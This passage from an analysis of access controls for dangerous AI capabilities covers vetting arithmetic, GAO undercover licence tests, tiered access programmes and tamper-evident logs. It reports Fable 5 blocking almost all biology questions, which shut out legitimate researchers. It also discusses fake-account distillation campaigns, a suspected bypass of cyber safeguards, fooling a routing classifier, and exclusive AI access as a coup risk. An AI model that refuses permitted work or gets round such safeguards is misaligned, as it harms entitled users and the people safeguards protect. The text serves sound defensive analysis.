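For an output that could help start a pandemic, the provider should look at the number of malicious users it approves, which is five. Suppose each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If another million honest people joined the service, the proportion of malicious users would fall by about half, but the probability of catastrophe would still be about 41%.

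To reduce the expected number of approved attackers to 0.01, vetting could miss no more than one in 10,000 malicious applicants. Stricter vetting usually also refuses more honest people. If the provider had to refuse 20% of legitimate applicants to reject 99% of malicious ones, it would turn away 199,980 honest people and still approve one attacker.

The example also treats the number of attackers and the rejection rate as fixed, but both depend on what attackers decide to do. People who expect to fail have little reason to apply, so those who do apply tend to be more likely to pass. Suppose that vetting deters 60 of the 100 attackers, and the other 40 prepare so well that only 75% of them are rejected. Ten get in, whereas a provider that had measured its 95% rejection rate on careless applicants would have expected two. Vetting would still have kept out 90 of the 100 attackers, but the provider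 would underestimate the remaining danger.

An attacker can also apply again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, about 64 of the original 100 attackers would get in at least once within 20 attempts. Identity checks are especially useful here because they help the provider recognise a returning applicant. A more capable model is also worth more to attackers, so more of them may apply. If 1,000 applied instead of 100, 50 would get through at the same 95% rejection rate.

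### Undercover tests of licences for radioactive materials

A provider can discover some of its wrongful refusals when people appeal, but an attacker who is wrongly approved has no reason to report the mistake. Undercover testers can find some of these wrongful approvals. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used such testers to check the licensing of radioactive materials. Hospitals use these materials to treat cancer, but someone could also put them in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences in some states, and state authorities issue them in others.

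GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes a 2007 test in which investigators applied for a licence on behalf of a company that existed only on paper. The NRC granted the licence.

GAO tested the system again for its 2016 report *Nuclear Security*. Investigators set up three fictitious companies and applied for a licence for each. The controls worked in two cases. The third company obtained a licence and then secured commitments from sellers for a category 2 quantity of material, on a five-category scale where category 1 is the most dangerous. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, nobody bought or shipped the material, and the state's reviewer had not followed all of the licensing procedures. The procedures may therefore have been better than the result suggests, but vetting still depends on how well staff carry them out.

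The most recent test checked whether the authorities had fixed the weaknesses found in the earlier ones. The NRC says the test began in 2020 and used five fictitious companies in four states. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators bought radioactive material from two US vendors and received it. GAO concluded that the NRC's system for verifying licences did not adequately protect against such purchases.

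GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require vendors to verify licences for category 3 quantities with the responsible authority. The NRC replied that it had ordered work on a rule for this in December 2021 and had since accelerated it. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of "dirty bomb" danger* (2022) reported an apparent disagreement about how quickly the NRC needed to act.

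The 2022 result is relevant to any AI provider that relies on credentials issued by others. A licensing authority can investigate every applicant thoroughly, but this does not protect the public if a seller fails to notice that a buyer has no valid licence. A provider that accepts biosafety certificates is in the seller's position and has to establish that each certificate is genuine, still valid and held by the person applying.

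GAO's tests prove that the system could fail, but not how often it did. One success in three attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 90% for the true success rate. The investigators were also looking for weaknesses, so their results are weak evidence of how a typical applicant would fare and better evidence about determined attackers, who matter most here.

An AI provider could commission similar tests, but even a perfect result would not rule out that some attackers could pass. If N independent undercover applicants all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that such an applicant passes is roughly 3/N. To show that vetting misses no more than one attacker in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 undercover applications, all of them rejected, and would have to assume that the testers were as capable as real attackers.

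### Records checks for access to dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program is a closer model for AI providers because it vets individual scientists as well as organisations. Anyone who wants access to the listed agents, which include Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, must have a security risk assessment. The FBI searches electronic records to check whether the person is in a category barred by law from access. The result is valid for three years.

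At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During that year, the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, for the following reasons:

| Reason for refusal | People |
|---|---|
| Unlawful presence in the United States | 7 |
| Conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 6 |
| Unlawful use of a controlled substance | 3 |
| Mental-health restriction in the statute | 1 |
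| Indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |

In 2023, the Federal Select Agent Program had 8,599 active assessments and refused 17 people. Four of them appealed, and none succeeded. These numbers are typical for the programme, which refused between 10 and 30 people a year from 2015 to 2023.

The 18 refusals were about 0.4% of all decisions in 2024, far below the 5% in the illustrative example. But this is not a true refusal rate, because the 4,210 approvals include renewals and people approved at more than one laboratory. It also leaves out people who did not apply because they knew they would fail. The programme may therefore deter more people than it refuses, though these figures do not show how many.

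The assessment is meant to keep dangerous agents from people "who may intend to use them for unlawful purposes, particularly bioterrorism". The five reasons for refusal are facts that an official can look up, and the law treats them as sufficient grounds to deny access, but none is a finding that someone had such an intention. The assessment could therefore exclude a harmless person who overstayed a visa and clear a citizen with no record who is planning an attack. The figures do not show how many of the 18 would have caused harm, or how many of those approved were dangerous.

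The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI was managing the assessments effectively, citing the FBI's targets for processing applications, its monitoring of progress and its appeals procedure. This is evidence that the FBI carries out the assessments competently, but it does not show how well they identify people who would misuse a pathogen.

The programme also has physical safeguards that an AI provider would lack. Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and laboratories needed permission to send the listed agents to one another. Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts that year. One lost item was later found, and the other eight cases resulted from record-keeping problems. Somebody can investigate a missing vial because the inventory no longer matches the contents of the freezer, but when an approved user copies an AI's answer, nothing appears to be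 missing. The programme's safety record therefore reflects more than its vetting, and a provider that copied only the records check should not expect the same results.

### Fake accounts at Anthropic

Records checks on a few thousand scientists are manageable, but a popular AI service may have hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using fake accounts to copy Claude's capabilities through distillation, which is training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often use distillation legitimately on their own models, but Anthropic does not allow others to copy Claude this way.

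Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In one case, a single network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. A ban based on past conduct has little effect if the provider cannot recognise the same customer under another name.

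Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Between its February post and September, Anthropic disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. All these figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models.

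Anthropic responded in February by announcing stronger verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. It also built systems to detect coordinated activity across accounts, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods reduced the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and claimed a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Much of the improvement came from restricting access to Claude's reasoning, which limits what the model reveals, so the reduction does not measure how well Anthropic's vetting works.

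A 99% reduction in fraudulent accounts is very valuable against distillation, because a competitor needs a large volume of outputs to train a model. It would be less reassuring when a single output could be catastrophic. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, 240 would have remained, and an attacker needs only one to obtain a dangerous protocol.

These campaigns mainly show that light checks on ordinary accounts are weak. Anthropic reported in September that it had observed no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models it does not offer to the general public. This is some evidence that stricter access helps, but the laboratories may have preferred models that were easier to reach. In that case, the lack of observed attempts does not show how well the restrictions would withstand a serious one.

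### The nationality rule of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the export-control directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. The controls ended on 30 June.

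Anthropic said it cut off everyone "to ensure compliance". It did not say it could not check nationality, but the directive's terms suggest why a selective block would have been difficult. Anthropic would have had to separate US nationals from foreign nationals, with no notice, among what it described as hundreds of millions of people.

The information a provider is likely to have already would not have established a user's nationality. The rule covered a French citizen in Boston but not an American in Paris, so neither a location nor a billing address would have shown whether it applied. A business account may belong to an American company whose employees come from twenty countries, and the provider may not know which of them is typing. Even a programme that had carefully verified each user's name and profession could have had no record of their nationality, which the directive required.

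Anthropic could have asked users to declare their nationality, but some would have given false answers. For illustration, if 100 million people had declared themselves US nationals and 0.1% of those declarations had been false, 100,000 foreign nationals would have kept their access. A rule that covers "any foreign national" allows no such errors. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that developers and their customers would need to consider whether they required internal controls to evaluate users' nationality.

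The government cited its national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic thought officials believed they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which limit its use for cybersecurity tasks. This account comes from a company that opposed the decision. If it is right, the government was using recipient control to compensate for a suspected failure of content control.

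When a provider cannot be sure that a model will refuse dangerous requests, letting fewer people use it lowers the risk while engineers look for a solution. A government may also have more power to investigate and punish its own citizens than people abroad. These reasons support restricting access in general, and perhaps access from abroad, but they give less support to excluding foreign nationals who live and work in the United States.

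Anthropic objected that the suspected bypass was narrow. In a demonstration it reviewed, the technique found a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had similar capabilities. No tester had found a method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards broadly, and Anthropic doubted that any provider could prevent every narrow bypass. It argued that withdrawing models on these grounds would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

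Whether or not the government's concern was justified, nationality is poor evidence of what someone will do with a model. As written, the rule would have excluded a foreign engineer working on Anthropic's safeguards but not an American criminal who knew how to bypass them.

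## Access tiers and who sets them

The nationality rule of June 2026 divided everyone into two groups and was meant to give one of them nothing. A provider that writes its own rules can make finer distinctions with access tiers, which are levels of permission that determine which capabilities or outputs a class of recipients may obtain. For example, a hospital might let all its doctors ask a dosing program about common drugs, but let only its oncology pharmacists ask about chemotherapy.

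### The parts of a tier

To build a tier, the provider has to choose a type of capability (such as advice on chemotherapy), a group of recipients (such as oncology pharmacists), a form of access and a set of conditions.

Access can take several forms. The provider can keep the model on its own servers and answer requests through an interface. It can instead host a modified version that refuses more requests or lacks some of the original's knowledge. Or it can give recipients the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so they can run it on their own computers.

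The conditions of access might include a limit on the number of users, a ban on lending the account or an end date. How well the provider can enforce them depends on the form of access. If a pharmacist breaks the rules while using the model through an interface, the provider can cut her off the same day. If she has the weights, she can keep using the model, copy it and train away its refusals, and the provider can only go to court to enforce the contract.

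### A four-level design for biological tools

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, work through these choices for models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. They wrote the framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Its two principles are that access should become stricter as a tool's risk rises, and that developers should balance security against fair access for everyone with a legitimate use.

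| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use an interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
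| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Suppose we number the requirements for users from 1 (none) to 4 (a specific project). A tool at risk level r calls for requirement r if the developer releases the full model. If the developer keeps the model on a server and offers only an interface, the requirement drops by one level, to a minimum of 1.

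Carter and Butchello justify this reduction on the grounds that the developer can still watch how people use the tool, keep the safeguards in place and question anyone whose requests look unusual. They concede that many of these oversight methods are underdeveloped, so the size of the reduction is a judgement about safeguards that developers have yet to build. That judgement is least convincing at level 4, because if one design from such a tool could help someone make a dangerous virus, an alert after the design is delivered may come too late.

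A developer can release only part of a model, for example by publishing the code, which reveals the method, and withholding the trained weights. If the training data is also available, withholding the weights keeps out only people who lack the skill or computing power to train a model that performs equally well.

Assigning the risk level is the hardest step. Ideally, specialists would assess what the tool can do and who might try to misuse it, but many academic developers have no access to such specialists. Carter and Butchello suggest that these developers compare their tool with a list of misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, then consider a higher level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. These factors do not automatically raise the level. The example at level 2 works across many domains of life, but nobody has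 confirmed its predictions in a laboratory.

The checks on users also become more demanding. At level 2, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation. At level 3, it might hold a video call or inspect a passport, and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it examines the project, for instance by reading the grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. Companies that make DNA to order often go further for risky sequences and request signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello accept lighter checks because a software tool supplies a design but no physical material.

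Offering a model through a hosted interface can serve fairness as well as security, at least for tools at the lower levels. A laboratory that lacks the computers or the specialist to run a large model gains little from published weights, but it could use a hosted version from an ordinary laptop. Fairness and security conflict when the developer has to decide who counts as legitimate.

The framework is based on case studies, interviews with developers and biosecurity experts, and a workshop in September 2025. These sources are reasonable evidence that developers could accept it, but much weaker evidence that its checks would stop a capable attacker, which nobody has tested.

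### One model with two sets of safeguards

NTI's framework assigns a single risk level to each tool. A single level would not suit a general-purpose model well, because the model may be harmless when it edits a letter and dangerous when it advises on virology. Anthropic deals with this by offering one model as two products that differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, introduced Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted recipients can use. Anthropic repeated the arrangement for the next version, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains.

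When someone sends Fable a request, a classifier checks whether it falls into a restricted area. If it doesn't, Fable answers. If it does, the system passes the request to one of Anthropic's Opus models. For Fable 5.1, the restricted areas included:

- research and development in the life sciences
- penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses
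- writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability
- scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities.

Users could still ask Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in software, which its predecessor had not allowed.

This is a joint rule of the form J(o, u), but besides delivery and refusal it allows an answer from a weaker model. A stranger who asks about protein design gets the weaker model's answer, while a vetted biologist gets one from the strongest model.

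Most users lose little from this. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks on which the safeguards intervened. But these scores are averages over many kinds of task, and a virologist whose every request goes to another model can't use the new model at all.

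The arrangement is safe only if the fallback model is much weaker in the restricted areas or has adequate safeguards of its own. Anthropic's figures suggest that the difference can disappear quickly. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein-design test, against 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. It also beat Mythos 5.1 on both of the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reported. Because the general public can use Opus 5.5, safeguarding only the Mythos models would have left a comparable capability unprotected. Anthropic avoids this by applying safeguards to the Opus models too and relaxing them only for vetted users. Providers should base tiers on capabilities and review them whenever an ungated model improves.

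In 2025, Google DeepMind described a different split, between a model that has a dangerous capability and another that lacks it. Like Wybitul's separately trained models, this split is robust, whereas someone who fools Fable's classifier reaches the same model that vetted users have. But Anthropic can change its boundary easily. In August 2026, it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology requests sent to the fallback model by about 85%. A developer that had removed the biology knowledge from the public model would have had to restore it through further training.

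### Anthropic's verification programmes

People who need what Fable withholds can apply to one of two programmes. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offered three tiers for security work. All three cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in what those models will do.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
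| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

For Defense Access, individuals show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A testing company can show, for example, a recognised accreditation or recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a vulnerability. A small company with none of these can instead show that it registered at least a year ago, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client.

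These requirements would have stopped, or at least delayed, some of the fictitious companies in GAO's tests of radioactive-material licences. A company that exists only on paper can wait a year and put up a website, but producing certified testers and a real client would be harder. A criminal group with skilled members could still qualify, because the evidence mostly shows that applicants are good at attacking computers.

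Some of the evidence is only the applicant's own attestation that it has the required security controls, which for the upper tiers include background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and strong authentication. Anthropic has grounds to expel an organisation that lied, but an attestation doesn't show that the controls exist. Refused applicants may also reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest people who forgot a document but gives attackers further attempts.

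Anthropic attaches conditions to approval. In every tier, it forbids extortion, election interference, attacks that overload a service and mass destruction of data, along with any request that has "stated malicious intent". The last rule covers only stated intent because vetting may not reveal what a careful attacker conceals. In the upper tiers, an organisation may add only members of the team it named in its application. Enrolment also normally requires Anthropic to retain the user's data. By default, recipients may work only on their own organisation's systems. A security company needs separate approval to serve clients, and usually its staff operate the model and clients see only the finished report.

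The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. The biology safeguards still apply to a penetration tester with Specialized Access who asks about virology. This is because the tiers are set by capability. Evidence that someone can test a bank's computers is irrelevant to whether they should receive protocols for growing viruses.

Life scientists apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more professional research. Anthropic reported in *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August 2026, that it had enrolled the first participants, and researchers could apply by late November. In both programmes, formal tiers have replaced a more improvised process in which Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand for organisational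 legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began with a pilot. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, accompanied the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on programming tasks for hours or days. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and set up classifiers to watch for suspicious activity. It expected these measures to hinder some honest security work, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" falls in the grey zone Wybitul describes.

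The pilot therefore divided users by identity and trust. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards, trusted users could do higher-risk work, and security teams that needed even more capable or permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI's usage policies still applied to all of them, and prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work and invited applications from teams with a record of repairing open-source software and critical infrastructure.

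OpenAI said it acted early because it expected many providers to offer models with strong cyber capabilities soon, including models whose weights anyone can download, and it wanted defenders to benefit first. On this view, an access tier gives defenders a head start. Its value depends on how much they fix before attackers get an equally capable model elsewhere, and a slow approval process shortens that head start.

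The programme later grew to include GPT-5.4-Cyber and then Daybreak. By November, Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a model called GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI and Anthropic now both sell general models to the public and reserve more permissive versions for people they have vetted.

OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* describes a narrower arrangement for biology, open to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The company considers each institution's biosafety, security controls and intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics. A scientist whose institution has no such agreement cannot get access based on her own qualifications.

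### Legitimate users who are shut out

Public-facing safeguards and eligibility rules can both wrongly exclude people. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and accepted that many refusals would be mistakes. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from researchers when they learned that an older model would answer their questions. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

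The August update mainly helped people with medical and educational questions. Fable still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and the programme for scientists had barely begun. So for much of the summer, professional biologists could neither use the public product for their work nor apply for the vetted one. A vetted tier makes up for strict public safeguards only once qualified people can join it, and a provider that announces both together should count the wait as a drawback.

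Access can also depend on an applicant's country. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add partners in the US and abroad. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi could have been ineligible despite having better credentials than an American applicant.

Formally open programmes can have a similar effect. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions and disadvantage newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Suppose 1,000 honest scientists apply from old universities and another 1,000 from new institutes, and the provider requires all of them to have publications and an institutional email address. If 95% of the university scientists and 60% of the institute scientists have both, the provider turns away 50 honest scientists from the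 universities and 400 from the institutes.

Checking institutional standing may add little security. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of these programmes could have publications, a government laboratory and a genuine grant. Evidence of institutional standing is therefore most useful against lone attackers, and much less useful for telling a state's weapons scientists from its public-health scientists.

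Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted more flexible criteria, and one wanted a human reviewer to judge unusual cases instead of an automated check. A reviewer can call a small institute or accept a reasonable explanation for a missing document. However, human review costs more and is less consistent, and a persuasive attacker might talk a reviewer into granting access. Academic developers with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even simple checks for years, so Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms to run the checks for them.

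Anthropic's alternative route for small testing companies names substitute evidence in advance, which allows some flexibility without relying on a reviewer's instinct. Individuals have no equivalent route, so an independent researcher with an excellent record can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, whatever he can prove. One argument for this is that an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose. But it disadvantages independent researchers, who have traditionally found many software vulnerabilities.

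Approved users can lose access as well. If an organisation exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 people, Anthropic suspends every workspace until the number falls, so an administrator's mistake could interrupt a team while it is defending its systems from an attack. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Users who rely on the model for their work therefore need a way to contest errors.

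### Who makes the decisions

Somebody has to decide which capabilities to restrict, what evidence qualifies a person for access, and whether an applicant has supplied it. These decisions require different knowledge. The developer knows most about what the model can do, a professional body knows whether a tester is competent, and a government may have intelligence about who is dangerous.

Anthropic makes most of the decisions for its own models, but it relies on outside bodies for certificates and accreditations and reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, moved into the top tier without a new approval for current models. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic planned to prioritise essential infrastructure, critical open-source software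 and safety testers as the programme grew. Those priorities are sensible for an emergency, but they also mean that decisions made quickly under earlier criteria still affect who has the most permissive access.

In an October version of the Cyber Verification Program's page, Anthropic gave some reasons for refusing an organisation. It considered the legal environment in which an organisation works and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or that an authority might compel access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are defensible, but an applicant cannot easily tell how much each one counts or what evidence would address it. By December, Anthropic had removed the list from the page, which left rejected applicants with less information about why they might have been refused.

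Developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power in the industry. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on which models they may use. Anthropic sells its own security product, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. In December, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications from companies that wanted to build products in which customers could prompt the model directly. It had a good safety reason, since such products would give the capability to people Anthropic had never vetted. But the rule also limits what Anthropic's competitors can sell, and an outsider cannot tell from the rule alone how much each consideration influenced it.

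Letting a government decide who gets access would remove the developer's commercial conflict of interest but introduce other conflicts. In June 2026, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers that the US government had approved. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, and the approval criteria were reportedly unclear. An official might exclude a company because of a classified warning about its owners, or because it had criticised the administration. If the government publishes neither its criteria nor its reasons, no one outside the government can tell which reason applied.

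### The concentration of power

Restricting access to dangerous capabilities also gives the people who keep that access an advantage over everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies exclusive access as one of the risk factors for a coup. Anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and their refusal has been a safeguard. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of these people's work. If only a few leaders could use the best systems for hacking, military planning or weapons development, they might no longer need people who would refuse. The danger may come from heads of government as well as company executives.

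Anthropic's current tiers are far from this. The public can use the same underlying model for most purposes, and the vetted version still has safeguards. The objection applies more strongly to future systems and to the habit of responding to each new danger by giving fewer people access.

Whether a vetted tier concentrates power depends on the alternative. It concentrates power compared with publishing the weights, but spreads it compared with keeping the model inside the company, because several hundred organisations then have a capability that only one would otherwise have. A strict content rule for the public does little to limit the developer's power, since the developer can usually run its own model without the safeguards. The developer and its staff are effectively the top tier in every scheme, even when they aren't listed as one. Someone worried about coups should therefore want rules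 for internal use at least as much as rules for customers.

Defenders of tiers can reply that objective criteria would make favouritism harder. If any company with a listed accreditation qualifies for Red Team Access, a developer that rejects an accredited competitor has to explain why. This approach suits the most dangerous tiers least, because attackers can prepare for a published checklist and few organisations have a legitimate reason to test a power grid. Reviewers will therefore want to judge each case individually, which gives them the most discretion in the tiers where exclusive access is most valuable.

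Outside oversight could compensate for some of that discretion. An auditor could compare accepted and rejected applications, or submit matched pairs that differ only in the applicant's country or commercial relationship with the developer. The US government already reviews applications for Anthropic's top tier, which gives some protection against the company abusing its position but none against the government doing so. Guarding against that requires an overseer who would not share in the advantage, such as a court, a legislative committee that includes the opposition, or an independent body with access to the records.

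Time limits on restrictions prevent a temporary advantage from becoming permanent. Restrictions already loosen as safeguards improve, as when Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities. Lifting them automatically after a set time would be reckless for some capabilities, because a method of building a pandemic virus would still be dangerous a year later. A safer rule would make each restriction lapse unless an independent reviewer renewed it and gave reasons.

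Even a strict time limit on restricting each model would not necessarily end vetted recipients' advantage, since they would move on to the next model. Suppose capability rises by two points a month and the public gets every model six months late. The vetted group then stays 12 points ahead indefinitely, although no restriction lasts more than six months. If progress doubles in speed, the same delay gives them a 24-point lead. A limit meant to prevent the concentration of power would therefore have to cap the size of the lead, so the permitted delay would have to shrink as progress accelerated.

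## What accountability logs can detect and deter

An accountability log is a protected record of who received which output and when. Vetting and access tiers take effect before a provider delivers an output, while the log becomes useful afterwards. A provider can use it to detect misuse in progress, to trace misuse to a person after harm has appeared, and to deter people who know the log exists. These uses call for different records, kept for different lengths of time.

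| Use | What the log must hold | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The text of prompts and outputs, or signals computed from it, linked across sessions and accounts | At least as long as the misuse takes |
| Attribution | The person behind each account, what that person received and when | Until somebody discovers the harm and investigates |
| Deterrence | Enough for detection and attribution to be likely | As long as recipients might still face consequences |

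Suppose that on Monday a pharmacist asks a hospital's dosing program for the largest safe dose of a heart drug. On Wednesday she asks how long the drug stays in the blood, and on Friday she asks which laboratory tests would detect it. Each question is ordinary for a pharmacist, but a reviewer who sees all three together might want to call her that day. To notice the pattern, he needs a log that shows the questions and that the same person asked them. He does not need her name until he decides to call.

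If nobody notices and a patient dies, investigators do need her name. An entry that gives only "ward 6 computer" would have been enough to raise the alarm, but it leaves them with a dozen suspects. The record also has to still exist when they look for it, and a court needs reason to believe that nobody has edited it.

Deterrence depends on what recipients believe. A hospital could deter some staff by announcing a log it never kept, at least until they heard of a colleague who had misused the program without consequences.

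### Making alterations visible

Someone who can edit a log can remove the evidence against themselves. Engineers can make such edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and for a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same string.

Take a log with four entries:

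- e₁: 09:00, account A, answer about warfarin
- e₂: 09:10, account B, answer about digoxin
- e₃: 09:20, account C, answer about morphine
- e₄: 09:30, account A, answer about insulin

In a hash chain, the program hashes each entry together with the previous hash. If ‖ means joining two texts end to end, the steps are:

1. h₁ = H(e₁)
2. h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
3. h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)
4. h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

The hospital sends h₄ to an outside auditor. If the owner of account B later changes "digoxin" to "aspirin", h₂ changes, and so do h₃ and h₄. When the auditor recomputes the chain, the result doesn't match the value on file, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the log. Without the outside copy, an insider who controlled the whole system could edit e₂ and recompute the hashes from h₂ onward.

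A chain is slow to check. To prove that e₁ belongs to a log of a million entries, the hospital would have to supply the 999,999 entries that follow it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs:

1. The program hashes each entry separately: a = H(e₁), b = H(e₂), c = H(e₃), d = H(e₄).
2. It hashes the results in pairs: p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d).
3. It hashes those two together to get the root, r = H(p ‖ q), and sends r to the auditor.

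To prove that e₃ is in the log, the hospital supplies e₃, d and p. The auditor computes c from e₃, then q from c and d, then r from p and q, and compares the result with the root on file. The auditor needs only two hashes besides the entry, and does not see the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), built a log on a tree of this kind for cases where nobody can trust the party that keeps it. Their design also lets an auditor check that today's log extends yesterday's without changing the old entries.

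If the checks succeed, nobody has altered the entries since the auditor received the root. An insider can still wipe the disk, but the auditor will find out.

The checks do not show that the program logged every event. If it had never logged the morphine answer, the tree would have three entries and still be consistent. An engineer can reduce this risk by writing the program so that it delivers an answer only after logging it, and a verifier may be able to prove that the program does so. But the entries can still be false. If the owner of account C was using a colleague's login, the tree preserves the wrong name. The log also does not record what the reader did next, so entry e₃ is the same whether the reader treated a patient with the morphine or stole it.

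### Deterrence as an inequality

Consider someone who could gain G by misusing an output. Let p_d be the probability that somebody detects the misuse, p_a the probability that they can then attribute it to him, and F the penalty he would suffer. If he weighs only these, he is deterred when

G < p_d × p_a × F.

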